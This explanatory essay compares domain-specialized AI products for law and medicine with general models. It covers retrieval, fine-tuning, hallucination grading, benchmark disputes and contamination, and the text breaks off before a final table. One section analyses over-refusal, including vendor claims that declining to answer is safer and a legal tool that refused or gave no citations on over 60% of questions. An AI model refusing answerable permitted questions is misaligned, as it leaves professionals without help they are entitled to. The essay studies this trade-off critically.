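# Are Domain-Specialized AI Products More Reliable Than General Models?

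## What specialized products are, and what reliable means

A domain-specialized AI product is software sold to one profession that uses a language model to answer questions and draft documents in that profession's field. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text how to generate more of it. Lawyers can buy CoCounsel Legal from Thomson Reuters, Lexis+ with Protégé from LexisNexis, or Harvey. Hospitals can buy UpToDate Expert AI or ClinicalKey AI, and investment banks can buy Rogo. The alternative is a general model such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, which its developer sells for any use.

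A general model is usually much cheaper than a specialized product. In July 2026 ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month, while CoCounsel started at about $784 a month for a solo attorney on an annual plan, roughly 39 times as much, according to National Law Review's *General-Purpose AI or Legal AI?* (2026). Some of the extra money pays for things that have little to do with accuracy, such as confidentiality terms and connections to a firm's own files. Habit also matters. In *The investment banking AI push is a rising tide* (2026), a banker told Semafor that OpenAI would face an obstacle even with a better product, because colleagues already work in Rogo.

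But accuracy is a large part of the pitch. Specialized products are assumed to make fewer errors in their field than general models do. Wolters Kluwer, which publishes the medical reference UpToDate, makes a strong version of this claim. Its AI product draws only on UpToDate articles, not the wider web, and the company says this eliminates the chance of hallucination, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer jumps into the AI market*. LexisNexis makes the milder claim that legal platforms are better suited than general AI to writing substantive memos. Whether either claim is plausible depends on what the vendor has added to the model.

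### The parts of a product

The bottom layer is the base model, the language model that writes the answers. Many of these products use a general model that the buyer could also use directly. All the models Harvey listed in May 2026 came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. *Why Harvey is Multi-Model by Design* (Grupen, 2026) describes matching models to tasks. It calls Claude Opus 4.6 strong at multi-step legal analysis and smaller models such as Gemini 3 Flash better suited to high-volume work. Rogo runs on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, among others. Thomson Reuters (2026) builds CoCounsel Legal on Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for programs that plan and carry out tasks with Claude, but it has also trained its own model for some functions.

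A specialized product's accuracy depends a good deal on its base model. On Harvey's own test of legal tasks, GPT-4.1 (April 2025) scored 78.4% and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) scored 91.7%. Switching between these models may change a product's accuracy more than a year of work on the rest of the product would.

The vendor writes instructions, normally hidden from the customer, that the base model receives before every question. They may tell it, for instance, to name the jurisdiction, to cite only the documents supplied, or to decline when those documents do not settle the matter. Many products also plan before answering. Harvey gives the example of a lawyer who asks whether a certain defense can defeat class certification in the Northern District of California. A planning model splits this into sub-questions and drafts a list of case-law searches for each. Other models run the searches and summarize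 the cases, and the planning model combines the results into one answer.

The publishers' clearest advantage is in the texts available for those searches. A document index is a collection of texts that the vendor has prepared for fast lookup, such as the court decisions and statutes in Westlaw, the practice guides in Practical Law, or the clinical articles in UpToDate. The search step picks a handful of passages from the index for each question. After the model has drafted an answer, some products check its citations. CoCounsel's Deep Research Verify, for example, tests whether a cited Westlaw or Practical Law source supports the specific claim it is cited for.

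Finally, human review can mean reviewing the source material or reviewing each answer. Wolters Kluwer's 7,600 expert clinicians write and review the articles in UpToDate, but they do not review the individual answers doctors receive. Doctors must check those themselves. Harvey likewise tells customers that its output needs verification, much as a junior colleague's work would.

So the choice between "specialized" and "general" is often between two systems with similar models inside. Vendors mostly agree; in *CoCounsel Legal, Reimagined. Fewer Steps. Bigger Outcomes*, Ashraf and Colbert (2026) argue on behalf of Thomson Reuters that every serious competitor has a good model and that the system around the model makes the difference. The company told Artificial Lawyer that it adds orchestration, legal content, verification layers and workflow controls to Claude (*Thomson Reuters, Anthropic +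 A Surprise Video*, 2026).

General models are just as hard to define. A general model may answer from memory, or it may search the web first. Since August 2026, lawyers with the right subscriptions have been able to use CoCounsel from inside Claude, so it is not obvious which product is answering. Artificial Lawyer's *Why Legal Research Needs a Specialist Layer* (2026) therefore recommends dropping the product categories and asking what each layer does. That question also helps in reading test results, because if a legal product beats a general model, the cause might be its documents, its search, its instructions, or a newer base model.

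### Retrieval-augmented generation and fine-tuning

Vendors have two main ways to put field knowledge into a system. One is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which adds relevant documents to the prompt without changing the model. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford-led study of legal research tools, gives the example of a user who asks what year the Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*. The system converts the question into a search, which may use keywords or lists of numbers that represent meaning, with similar texts getting similar numbers. The search returns the record for *Brown*, with its date. The system then puts that record and the question into a single prompt, and the model writes "1954" with a link to the case. Without the search, the model would have to rely on its training. That is enough for *Brown*, which appears in many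 texts, but for an obscure district court case the model might produce a plausible but wrong year. Magesh and colleagues compare answering with the search to an open-book exam and answering without it to a closed-book one. Medical products work in the same way. Elsevier's support page *Which large language models (LLMs) does ClinicalKey use?* (2026) describes search engines that fetch documents and several language models that then summarize the relevant portions.

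Fine-tuning changes the model itself. The vendor continues training an existing model on text or examples from the field, and each example slightly adjusts the billions of internal numbers (the weights) that determine what the model writes. The most detailed recent case is Thomson, which Thomson Reuters launched in August 2026. It was built from Qwen3.5-397B, whose weights anyone can download, according to the paper *Thomson* by Chen, Parker and colleagues. A laboratory that Thomson Reuters runs jointly with Imperial College London first realigned the model's values, and the company then trained it further with a focus on legal, tax and journalistic work. The final training run cost under $450,000, and the whole development cost about $40 million. Lawyers spent thousands of hours choosing between pairs of outputs, and the training used their choices, according to *How we built Thomson* (Kardos-Nyheim,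 2026).

The difference matters when the law changes. A publisher can add today's ruling to an index and the next answer can use it, while a fine-tuned model's knowledge stays the same until someone trains it again. A vendor can do both, and Thomson Reuters (2026) claims that its training produces gains that access to content alone does not. Buyers should ask which they are getting, because product descriptions can be vague. For example, Harvey's help page says that "domain-specific models" trained on legal documents reduce hallucinations, but its list of current models contains only general ones.

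### What counts as an error

"Reliable" can mean several things, and so can "hallucination", the most familiar failure. *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a research survey by Alansari and Luqman (2025), defines hallucination as fluent text that is factually inaccurate or lacks support from external evidence. If a source names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and the model adds the year she finished the manuscript, the addition is a hallucination under one common usage, even if the year is right, because the source does not contain it. A vendor may instead use the word only for invented citations. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would then count as free of hallucinations.

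Their own scheme avoids both problems by grading correctness and grounding separately. An answer is correct if it is true and relevant. Correct answers are then graded for grounding, which requires that the cited source apply and support the statement. An answer counts as hallucinated if it is incorrect or if it is misgrounded, meaning that it is correct but cites a source that does not support it. Here is how the scheme treats five replies to the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage.

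| Reply | Correctness | Grounding | Overall label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015), which established the right | Correct | Grounded | Accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966), which concerns police questioning | Correct | Misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| Yes, with no citation | Correct | Ungrounded | Incomplete |
| No, there is no such right | Incorrect | Not graded | Hallucinated |
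| The system declines to answer | Refusal | Not graded | Incomplete |

The legal conclusion in the *Miranda* reply is right, so a test that checked only conclusions would pass it. But a lawyer who copied the reply into a brief would be citing a real case for something it does not say, and nobody would notice without reading the case. Because such errors are hard to notice, Magesh and colleagues think they may be more dangerous than invented cases.

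Grounding also has a narrower sense in computer science, where it means only that the answer sticks to the documents supplied. Kardos-Nyheim's measure of "factuality" for Thomson is close to this. It tests whether the cited source supports each claim in a research report. This is useful, but an answer that accurately repeats a decision since overruled could score well on it yet would fail under the Stanford scheme.

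Omission is the main problem the Stanford scheme misses. It counts an incomplete answer as correct if nothing in it is false. Kardos-Nyheim describes legal research questions where a good answer needs fifteen components and a plausible-looking one has nine. If all nine are true and properly cited, the Stanford scheme labels the answer accurate. A rubric that lists the fifteen components would give it 60%. Neither grade is wrong, but a reader who saw only the first would think much better of the product than a reader who saw only the second.

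In medicine, stating or recommending something wrong is usually called an error of commission, and leaving out something that a correct answer needed is called an error of omission. Wolters Kluwer's researchers found both when they tested other companies' tools. One answer made an error of commission by recommending carotid artery surgery for a patient who did not need it. Another made an error of omission when it failed to ask whether the patient might be pregnant before recommending drugs that can harm a fetus, which made the recommendation unsafe. Because these examples come from a competitor and include no error rate, they do little more than illustrate the two categories.

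A reliable product should also be consistent, so that rewording a question does not change the substance of the answer. For example, it should reach the same conclusion whether a lawyer asks if a client can still sue or if the limitation period has expired. An ordinary accuracy score does not measure this. Suppose that in a hypothetical test, a system gets 80 of 100 questions right in one wording and 80 right in another. It may have got the same 80 right both times, or it may have got as few as 60 right in both wordings. In the second case, users would have much less reason to trust any single answer, even though the accuracy scores are the same.

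### Why refusals complicate the comparison

A refusal is a response in which the system declines to answer. Vendors often design their products to do this. A Thomson Reuters executive told Computing, in *‘Frankly we’re a bit lucky’*, that the company's tool will report that the data is not good enough where ChatGPT would make something up. The 2024 preprint of *Hallucination-Free?* quotes a statement from Casetext, which first developed CoCounsel, promising that the product would answer from reliable sources or not at all.

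This is sometimes sensible, but it makes hallucination rates easy to misread. In a hypothetical example, two systems each receive 100 questions, and every reply is accurate, hallucinated or a refusal.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | 34 | 85 |
| Hallucinated answers | 6 | 10 |
| Refusals | 60 | 5 |
| Hallucinations as a share of questions asked | 6% | 10% |
| Hallucinations as a share of answers given | 15% | 10.5% |

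System A has the lower hallucination rate, and its vendor could truthfully advertise this. But it gives well under half as many useful answers, and when it does answer, it is more likely to be wrong.

On these numbers, System A is never the right purchase, even where mistakes do serious harm. Suppose an accurate answer scores 1, a refusal 0 and a hallucination −*c*. System A then scores 34 − 6*c* and System B scores 85 − 10*c*. A beats B only when *c* exceeds 12.75, and by then both scores are negative, so the buyer would do better with no tool. The result changes if A's refusals fall on the questions it would have got wrong. With 38 accurate answers, 2 hallucinations and the same 60 refusals, A beats B once *c* passes about 5.9, and it remains better than no tool until *c* reaches 19. Refusals are valuable when they replace wrong answers, and a buyer cannot tell from the refusal rate alone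 whether they do.

Refusal on this scale is plausible. One of the commercial legal tools that Magesh and colleagues tested either refused to answer or answered without citations on more than 60% of their questions.

### Who grades, and what the model has already seen

Magesh and colleagues assigned these labels by hand, which is slow, so many larger tests use an LLM judge, a language model that grades each answer given the question and usually a rubric or a reference answer. This makes it practical to grade thousands of long answers. However, the judge may favor longer answers or answers in a style like its own, and it may miss a legal or medical error that it would have made itself. To guard against this, researchers can have experts grade a sample and publish how often the judge agrees with them.

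Experts also disagree when they grade answers. Kardos-Nyheim cites a test called LEXam, in which three legal experts scored the same answers on a ten-point scale. Their scores differed by nearly two points on average, and their agreement was 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A gap of a few percentage points between two products may therefore reflect differences in grading more than differences in the products.

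Contamination, where a model's training data includes the test questions or their answers, is a separate problem. The model's score then partly measures memorization, and the model will do worse on a client's new question than the score suggests. Published exam questions are the most likely to be in training data. In the Stanford study, 40 of the 202 questions came word for word from existing collections, and the team wrote or adapted the other 162. A specialized product inherits any contamination in its base model, so contamination can raise the scores on both sides of a comparison. It can also favor one side if that side runs on a newer model whose training data includes the published test.

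## Three views, and where they disagree

People who build, study or use these products hold three main views on their reliability. Vendors and some professionals who use their products think that specialization makes AI more reliable. Many AI researchers expect the best general models to match or beat products built for one field. Others think that the label "specialized" predicts little about reliability, so a buyer has to test each system on the task at hand.

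The dispute turned bitter in June 2026, when a team at NYU Langone Health published *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, 2026) in *Nature Medicine*. In the study, three general models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) outscored UpToDate Expert AI and OpenEvidence, a chatbot that answers doctors' questions from the medical literature. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that the company behind OpenEvidence wrote to the journal's editors calling for a retraction and a public apology.

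### The case for specialization

David Wong, chief product officer of Thomson Reuters, begins *Legal AI is splitting in two* (2026) with a story about a company's general counsel who tried Claude, a general model, for contract review. Claude drew on Wikipedia. Wong argues that it used the open web because it had no legal research database to search, not because it lacked intelligence. He thinks any system would fail in a similar way under those conditions, however capable its model.

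He also thinks this matters for only part of a lawyer's work. Comparing a contract with a company's own playbook requires no case law, and Wong says Anthropic's legal plugin does this extremely well. Checking an agreement against current statutes does require authoritative sources, which are hard to assemble because the law is scattered across jurisdictions, some of it is not fully digital, and it changes constantly. Thomson Reuters employs thousands of legal experts to organize and update its collection, and Wong says the content took decades and billions of dollars to build.

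If Wong is right, a specialized product should do better where the answer depends on sources a general model cannot reach. His argument gives no reason to expect an advantage elsewhere. This is much narrower than the claim that legal AI products are more accurate at legal work.

Keith Siau, a British gastroenterologist, similarly warns that general models learn from unvetted text, including blogs and social media. But in *Please stay seated* (2025), he also points out that the medical literature contains flawed studies and conflicting guidelines. A model trained only on journals would still learn from bad evidence unless experts filtered it first. Clinical vendors offer both access to journals and filtering. According to the investment research site Contrary Research, OpenEvidence signed content partnerships with the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* in 2025, and it gives no answer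 when the research on a question is inconclusive.

Another reason concerns checking. Tyler Alexander, who is responsible for CoCounsel's reliability at Thomson Reuters, agrees with Magesh and colleagues that misgrounded citations can be more dangerous than invented cases. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes an internal test that checks each claim against the passage cited for it. The test distinguishes reasonable inferences that the cited passage partly supports from claims whose real support is in a different authority, because the two failures have different technical causes.

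Good citations can also make a tool more useful, even when its answers are no more accurate. Jonathan Choi, a law professor at Washington University, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Thomson, the model that Thomson Reuters trained, some of his corporate tax students' harder questions. All three answered correctly. In a comment on Thomson Reuters' *Meet Thomson* page, Choi says he preferred Thomson's responses overall and especially liked the links to treatises.

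Alexander puts the most weight on expert review. Attorney-editors write and maintain the content in Westlaw and Practical Law. Lawyers also write the tasks that Thomson Reuters uses to test CoCounsel, and they judge the results. In one task, from Jon Faria, a former antitrust partner at Kirkland & Ellis, the system receives only an antitrust complaint against a client. It has to pick out the important facts, research the law on each claim and possible defense, and write the client a memo. Alexander argues that someone who has done this work knows what a usable memo contains. His post explains why specialization might help, but it doesn't show by how much because it gives no general model's score on these tasks. In medicine, Doximity, which sells a rival to OpenEvidence, has specialist physicians review a subset of its AI's answers for accuracy, strength of evidence and possible bias.

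Finally, a vendor with one kind of customer can design for that customer. Joel Selanikio, a pediatrician at Georgetown University Hospital, told Spichak that he gets better answers from OpenEvidence than from frontier models, partly because its layout suits clinicians and it gives references. The vendor's hidden instructions to the model may also matter. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) tested AI systems on questions that primary care doctors send to specialists. An extra prompt asking for complete recommendations improved the general models but made the clinical products worse. The researchers think the clinical vendors had probably already tuned their own instructions. On this view, the vendor has written instructions that a busy doctor would otherwise have to write or would skip.

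Thomson Reuters applies the same reasoning to long assignments. Its *Legal AI in 2026* concedes that general models may match specialized tools on isolated tasks, but argues that legal work consists of connected stages, such as research, drafting and review. Alexander (2026), in *Why Legal AI Needs a New Standard*, adds that an early error carries forward and that the final document can still look coherent. Suppose a job has eight stages, with independent errors that nobody catches. A system that gets each stage right 97% of the time will finish the whole job without error about 78% of the time, compared with about 92% for a system that gets each stage right 99% of the time. So a difference too small to notice on single questions could matter a lot over a whole assignment. Thomson Reuters also claims that general models lack the means to coordinate such work. That is less clear, since CoCounsel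 Legal is itself built on Anthropic's toolkit for doing so.

Thomson Reuters has made two different arguments about models. In March 2026 it called them "table stakes" and stressed the system around them. In July, Hron and Schwarz argued in *Thomson Reuters Built Its Own AI Model* (2026) that professional work needs models built for its own domains and standards. They described the company's model, Thomson, as the result of a bet made in 2024, when others expected access to general models to be enough. The two arguments are compatible, but the evidence could support one without the other. For example, a trusted library might prevent many errors even if training a model on legal text didn't help.

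### The case for general models

Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the NYU study, told Spichak that once general models are large and complex enough to take in text, images or data from specialty domains, "they often outperform smaller bespoke models." A large general model may have learned much of what the smaller one was trained on, as well as much else that helps it reason. The NYU team gave a similar explanation in the draft they submitted to *Nature Medicine*, citing larger training corpora and more advanced alignment (training a model to follow instructions and behave as intended).

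One of the journal's reviewers suggested that general models have a further advantage because developers update them more often. This should help even against products that run on general models, because a vendor has to adapt and retest its product before switching to a new model. A customer who uses the general model directly can use the new model on the day of its release.

A specialized product can lose its lead quickly, as Harvey's did. In 2024, Harvey said that its proprietary models outperformed leading general models on BigLaw Bench, its own test of legal tasks. By May 2025, it reported that seven models, three of them from companies other than OpenAI, could beat that original system when used inside its platform. It added that because general models had improved at basic legal reasoning, it could concentrate on carrying out tasks, using a firm's own knowledge and helping people work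 together. Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) reports that general models' scores rose from 60% for the GPT-4o generation to 90% for the GPT-5 generation. Every customer of the general models therefore received, with the next upgrade, the advantage in legal reasoning that Harvey had paid for.

This is why some commentators expected the NYU result. In Marginal Revolution's *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks*, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that the result did not surprise him at all. He said the same point, in more general form, is a big reason his grant program, Emergent Ventures, quickly turns down a fairly large number of proposals. Other clinical studies have had similar results. In *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care*, for example, blinded raters preferred ChatGPT-5 Thinking to two medical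 systems.

Ghassemi's remark is about smaller models, but many specialized products are built on a frontier model. Scale cannot explain why such a product would do worse than the same model used directly. To explain that, a supporter of general models has to argue that the added parts do nothing or do harm. Eric Oermann, the senior author of the NYU study, suspects something like this. In *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026), he says that medical vendors all advertise retrieval and great content, and he asks whether these really make the answers better. Retrieval can fetch the wrong references, and a model that relies on them may give a worse answer than it would have without them.

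The advantage of general models may also be temporary. The reviewer who mentioned faster updates suggested that general models' progress might slow, and that the benefits of training for one field could then become visible. Ghassemi does not conclude that doctors should switch to general models. She thinks physicians rate them higher overall partly because the models are more fluent and conversational, and that there is too little evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patients' health.

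### The case for testing each system

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) state the third position most carefully, although their own test favored a specialized product. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, physicians compared answers from the June 2026 version of OpenEvidence with answers from Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, and preferred OpenEvidence. The researchers did not find this very surprising, since the company had tuned its product for the doctors who asked those questions. They warn that a tool tailored to one setting may not do as well in another, and add that general models could still serve similar purposes.

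They attribute the conflict with the NYU study to the two teams having tested different things. The NYU team took its real clinical questions from a hospital's internal version of ChatGPT, while Feng and colleagues took theirs from OpenEvidence. Doctors may use the two tools for different purposes and phrase their questions differently. Oermann told Palmer that NYU physicians tended to write short questions, and that those in the other study were far longer. So each kind of system did best on questions that doctors had already chosen to ask that kind. If this explains the results, a hospital would learn more from testing systems on a sample of its own doctors' questions than from either study's headline result.

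Adam Rodman, who directs AI programs at the Shapiro Center for Research and Education, already chooses his tools by task. He told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general model when he wants a second opinion on a tricky case. This makes sense if the two tasks need different abilities. A dose is written down somewhere, so the tool needs to find the right page and let the doctor check it. In a difficult case, the answer may not be written anywhere, and the model has to weigh many facts about one patient.

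But Rodman's own research does not clearly support this division. In the July 2026 version of the study by Wu and colleagues, on which he is a senior author, the clinical products outperformed general models on cases that primary care doctors had found hard enough to refer to a specialist. Those cases sound more like his second category than his first. A sensible rule about which tool suits which task can therefore be wrong, and on the third view the rule needs testing as much as the label does.

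Ethan Goh, also a senior author on that study, told Palmer that doctors use AI for more than one thing, and his group has built a set of tests to measure different clinical abilities. Selanikio prefers OpenEvidence but wants continuing evaluation that compares medical products with each other as well as with general models. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, an earlier version of the NYU paper, that people often present clinical tools as safer or more reliable, but independent researchers have rarely measured whether they are.

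Some people would go further and test the user along with the tool. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski describes a study of an AI system in Kenyan primary care clinics. Clinicians ignored just over 60% of its suggestions for editing their documentation, and when they did act on a suggestion, they were more likely to adopt a harmful one than a beneficial one. Testing the AI alone would not have shown how clinicians responded to its suggestions.

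The obvious difficulty is cost. Feng and colleagues needed 149 physicians to compare four systems, and acknowledge that the expense of expert ratings makes it hard to keep such a test current. A two-person law firm cannot run a similar test for each product and type of work, so it will have to rely on a general rule. "Buy the one made for lawyers" is easy to follow, but the firm needs to know whether it is right more often than chance.

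### What evidence could settle

Some of the dispute can't be settled yet, because hardly anyone has measured how these tools affect patients or clients. Evidence can address four narrower disagreements.

The cleanest test of whether retrieval prevents errors would give one model the same questions with no search, with open web search, and with a licensed library. If errors fell sharply only with the library, that would favor specialization as Wong describes it. If web search did about as well, the case for general models would be stronger, since buyers can get web search without a specialized product. If the library helped with lookups but not with hard cases, that would support choosing by task.

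Vendors do not always give the models they compare the same sources. Thomson Reuters compared its Thomson model, searching Westlaw and Practical Law, with frontier models searching the web. In LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Says Its Homegrown AI Model Now Rivals the Frontier Labs* (2026), Bob Ambrogi objected that this measured the sources more than the models. Joel Hron, the company's chief technology officer, then told him about another internal test in which four models all searched Thomson Reuters content. Overall scores ran from 0.81 to 0.91, and Thomson scored 0.89, so at least one other model did better with the same library. An advantage that comes from the library therefore does not necessarily favor the specialized product, because a buyer may be able to connect the library to a general model.

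**Does domain training help?** The basic test compares a model before and after training on the field, with the same documents and instructions. Morano (2026) reports that Harvey used such training to raise an open general model, GLM-5.1, from 85.3% to 91.3% on Harvey's own benchmark, ahead of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Supporters of general models can accept this result and still ask whether the lead will last and whether better instructions would have achieved as much. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes Medprompt, a set of prompting methods with which a general model matched or exceeded medically fine-tuned ones on standard tests.

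The case for domain training would be strong if the trained model beat a well-prompted version of its starting model on new questions and stayed ahead of the next general releases. If its lead vanished within a few months, as Harvey's did after 2024, that would favor general models. The third view predicts gains on some tasks within the field and none on others. Hron and Schwarz's own figures partly fit this pattern, with Thomson ranking first of four models on one legal test and third on another.

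**Who wins in independent tests?** If specialization makes products more reliable, specialized products should usually win in their own field, no matter who writes the questions. On the second view, the newest general models should win or tie. On the third, the winner should change with the task, and knowing which systems are specialized should do little to help predict it. A long run of wins for either side would refute that last prediction.

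Mixed results do not prove the third view, because one of the tests may be flawed. In medicine, the summer of 2026 produced one prominent win for general models and two for clinical products. The best way to find out why would be to run the same systems on the NYU and OpenEvidence questions, with the same physicians grading both sets. If the winner changed with the question set, the task would probably explain the split. If the same side won both times, one of the original studies probably misjudged the systems. Feng and colleagues have published their questions, but they note that the NYU set is not yet public, so outsiders cannot run this test.

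**Are the tests fair?** Clinical vendors make three main complaints about the NYU study. Two of its three question sets were public, so general models may have seen the answers in training. AI models graded one of those sets, and Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of the Wolters Kluwer division that owns UpToDate, told Palmer that such graders "tend to reward family resemblance." The researchers also typed questions into the clinical products' websites but sent them to the general models through an API, a connection for other software. The journal's reviewers had raised all three points before publication.

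During peer review, the NYU team added 100 unpublished questions with 12 physicians as blinded graders, and the general models stayed ahead. That is a reasonable reply to the first two complaints, though OpenEvidence objects that the researchers did not explain how they chose the questions. The complaint about access has some support from Wu and colleagues, who found that clinical products scored lower when tested by hand than through an API wherever they had both results, although they ran the two tests at different times.

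One problem with the study by Feng and colleagues, which they disclose, is that OpenEvidence supplied the questions and ran the survey of physicians. To check whether the choice of questions had favored the product, the researchers also used questions from HealthBench, a public test created by OpenAI. OpenEvidence still came out ahead, but by less. If its lead shrank further when someone else collected the questions and recruited the graders, that would favor general models. If rankings kept changing with each reasonable choice of questions, graders and prompts, there would be no single fair test, roughly as the third group expects.

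A company's objections to a test may depend on how well its own product scores. OpenEvidence announced a perfect score on the US medical licensing exam in 2025, and Kucharski wonders whether it would have dismissed the exam if its product had done badly. In June 2026 the company criticized the NYU study for using MedQA, a public set of multiple-choice medical questions. In September it announced that a new model had scored 100% on MedQA (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*).

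Both sides say they want studies that track what happens to patients. Oermann suggested to Palmer that researchers follow the patients of doctors with and without access to these models. Daniel Nadler, OpenEvidence's chief executive, proposed comparing readmissions, medical errors, malpractice claims and deaths across health systems that had adopted different tools by chance. Goh thinks this comparison is possible, but says researchers would have to control for many other differences between the hospitals.

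## Does searching a trusted library prevent errors?

Searching a trusted library prevents some errors. It gives the model facts it never learned and gives the reader sources to check. But the search can return the wrong text, and the model can misuse what it finds. A buyer who knows that a product draws on Westlaw or UpToDate therefore still doesn't know how often its answers are right.

### Following a question through the search

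In spring 2024, three legal products, Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions Magesh and colleagues asked them. The products list the documents they retrieve, so the researchers could compare each answer with those documents and judge where it had probably gone wrong. Most of the examples in this section come from their study.

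The library may not contain the right document. Ask Practical Law AI searched only articles by Thomson Reuters' in-house lawyers, so it could not find an answer that appeared only in a court decision. It usually declined to answer. Lexis+ AI did worse when the researchers asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case, but a different judge wrote the opinion and it has hardly ever been cited. The shared name "Luther" probably explains the match.

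A search can miss the right document even when the library contains it. One bar exam question asked whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a wrongful death suit after a plane crash. Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, but the question was about negligence. A lawyer would recognize that before searching. Finding the right document required some of the legal reasoning that the document was supposed to help with.

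A search can also return a passage that resembles the question but does not apply. Lexis+ AI cited a case about deadlines in tax court when asked about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, it relied on a definition of "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. Most search software ranks passages by how closely their text resembles the question, but whether a legal text applies often depends on the court, the place and the date, which may barely affect that ranking.

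Removing overruled cases from a legal library would not prevent every error based on outdated law. When the researchers tested Lexis+ AI, it presented the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as the current test for abortion restrictions, although the Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in 2022. The answer linked to a different case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which described the *Casey* standard but would have stayed in the library because no court had overturned it. In an answer about vehicle searches, Lexis+ AI presented the rule from *Arturo D.* as good law and cited the decision that overturned it.

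The model can misread a document even when the search finds the right one. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the claim that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has recovered part of the loan money. The Supreme Court held the opposite in that case. In another answer, the tool treated a company's announcement about property in the game Second Life as a court's ruling.

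The model may also favor what it learned in training over what the search returned. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) studied this in *Retrieved but Not Read*, using footballers who had recently changed clubs. In one prompt, they stated that Anthony Gordon plays for Newcastle United, included his current Wikipedia page, which names Barcelona, and asked for his club. They then estimated which club the model favored at each layer, or successive stage, of its computation. When a small open model called qwen3-8b got such questions wrong, the new club typically led in earlier layers before the old one overtook it in the final layers. So the page influenced the model but did not determine its answer. The model's training may not be the only cause of these errors, since the prompt itself stated the old club.

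Finally, the question itself may contain a mistake. One question to Ask Practical Law AI wrongly assumed that Justice Ginsburg had not joined the Supreme Court's decision legalizing same-sex marriage. The product accepted this and added more false information about the case. Searching may not help much here, because few documents deny things that nobody has claimed. But products can catch such mistakes. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for a case showing that negligent government action can violate due process, it explained that negligence is not enough and cited supporting cases.

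Magesh and colleagues estimated how often four broad causes contributed to each product's hallucinations.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search failed to find the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply to the question | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Error of reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreement with a false premise | 6% | 0% | 3% |

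The columns add up to more than 100% because one answer can have several causes. The researchers could not see exactly which passages reached the model, so the causes listed are informed judgments. Still, Lexis+ AI and Westlaw differ greatly. Better search might have fixed many of Lexis+ AI's errors, but most of Westlaw's involved bad reasoning, often about documents that seemed relevant.

### What a working link proves

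A clickable citation proves only that the cited document exists. In the *Reynolds* example, the link worked and the case was valid, which made a wrong answer look more reliable.

Some products may add citations in a way that makes checking harder. Magesh and colleagues repeatedly found rules from overruled cases in the output of Westlaw's tool, with no citations to those cases. They suspect that the tool generated the text first, added citations in a second pass, and omitted any case that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If so, a feature meant to protect lawyers removed citations from the claims most likely to be false.

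Official sources don't guarantee a correct answer either. In one of the tests by Walters and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, had to check whether Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive on August 8, 2026. It answered that he was, although Enrique Lores had replaced him on March 1. The model had run one search, received 18 results and opened none. It cited an outdated article on PayPal's website.

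A true statement can also have a poor citation. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), medical experts checked the passages that two models cited. Only 41% of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o cited were relevant to the question. Of its statements that cited an irrelevant passage, 95% were factual, compared with 97% of those that cited a relevant one. The model probably produced most of these facts from its training and attached whatever the search had returned. A doctor who followed the link would find no support for a correct statement, and could not easily tell it from an incorrect one.

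Links do help people who open them. When Walters and colleagues asked models for an answer with a source, 27 of the 33 citations attached to outdated answers led to pages that contradicted the answer, so a reader who checked the source would usually have caught the problem. Among up-to-date answers, only 6 of 694 citations led to pages that contradicted the answer.

### Errors when the whole law is in the library

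*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, August 2026) tested systems whose libraries contained all the law they needed. One library was the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, in English, and the other was Luxembourg's civil code, in French. The researchers built eight systems by combining each of two search methods with each of four models. The search methods were BM25, which matches keywords, and E5, which matches meaning. The models were GPT-4, GPT-5 and two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mixtral-8x7B.

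They used 317 questions that GPT-4 drafted and a legal expert checked. Software split each answer into factual claims and compared these with the evidence. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained at least one unsupported or contradicted claim. They then tested six of the systems on 142 new questions written by hand by another legal expert. The table gives the share of hallucinated answers for those six.

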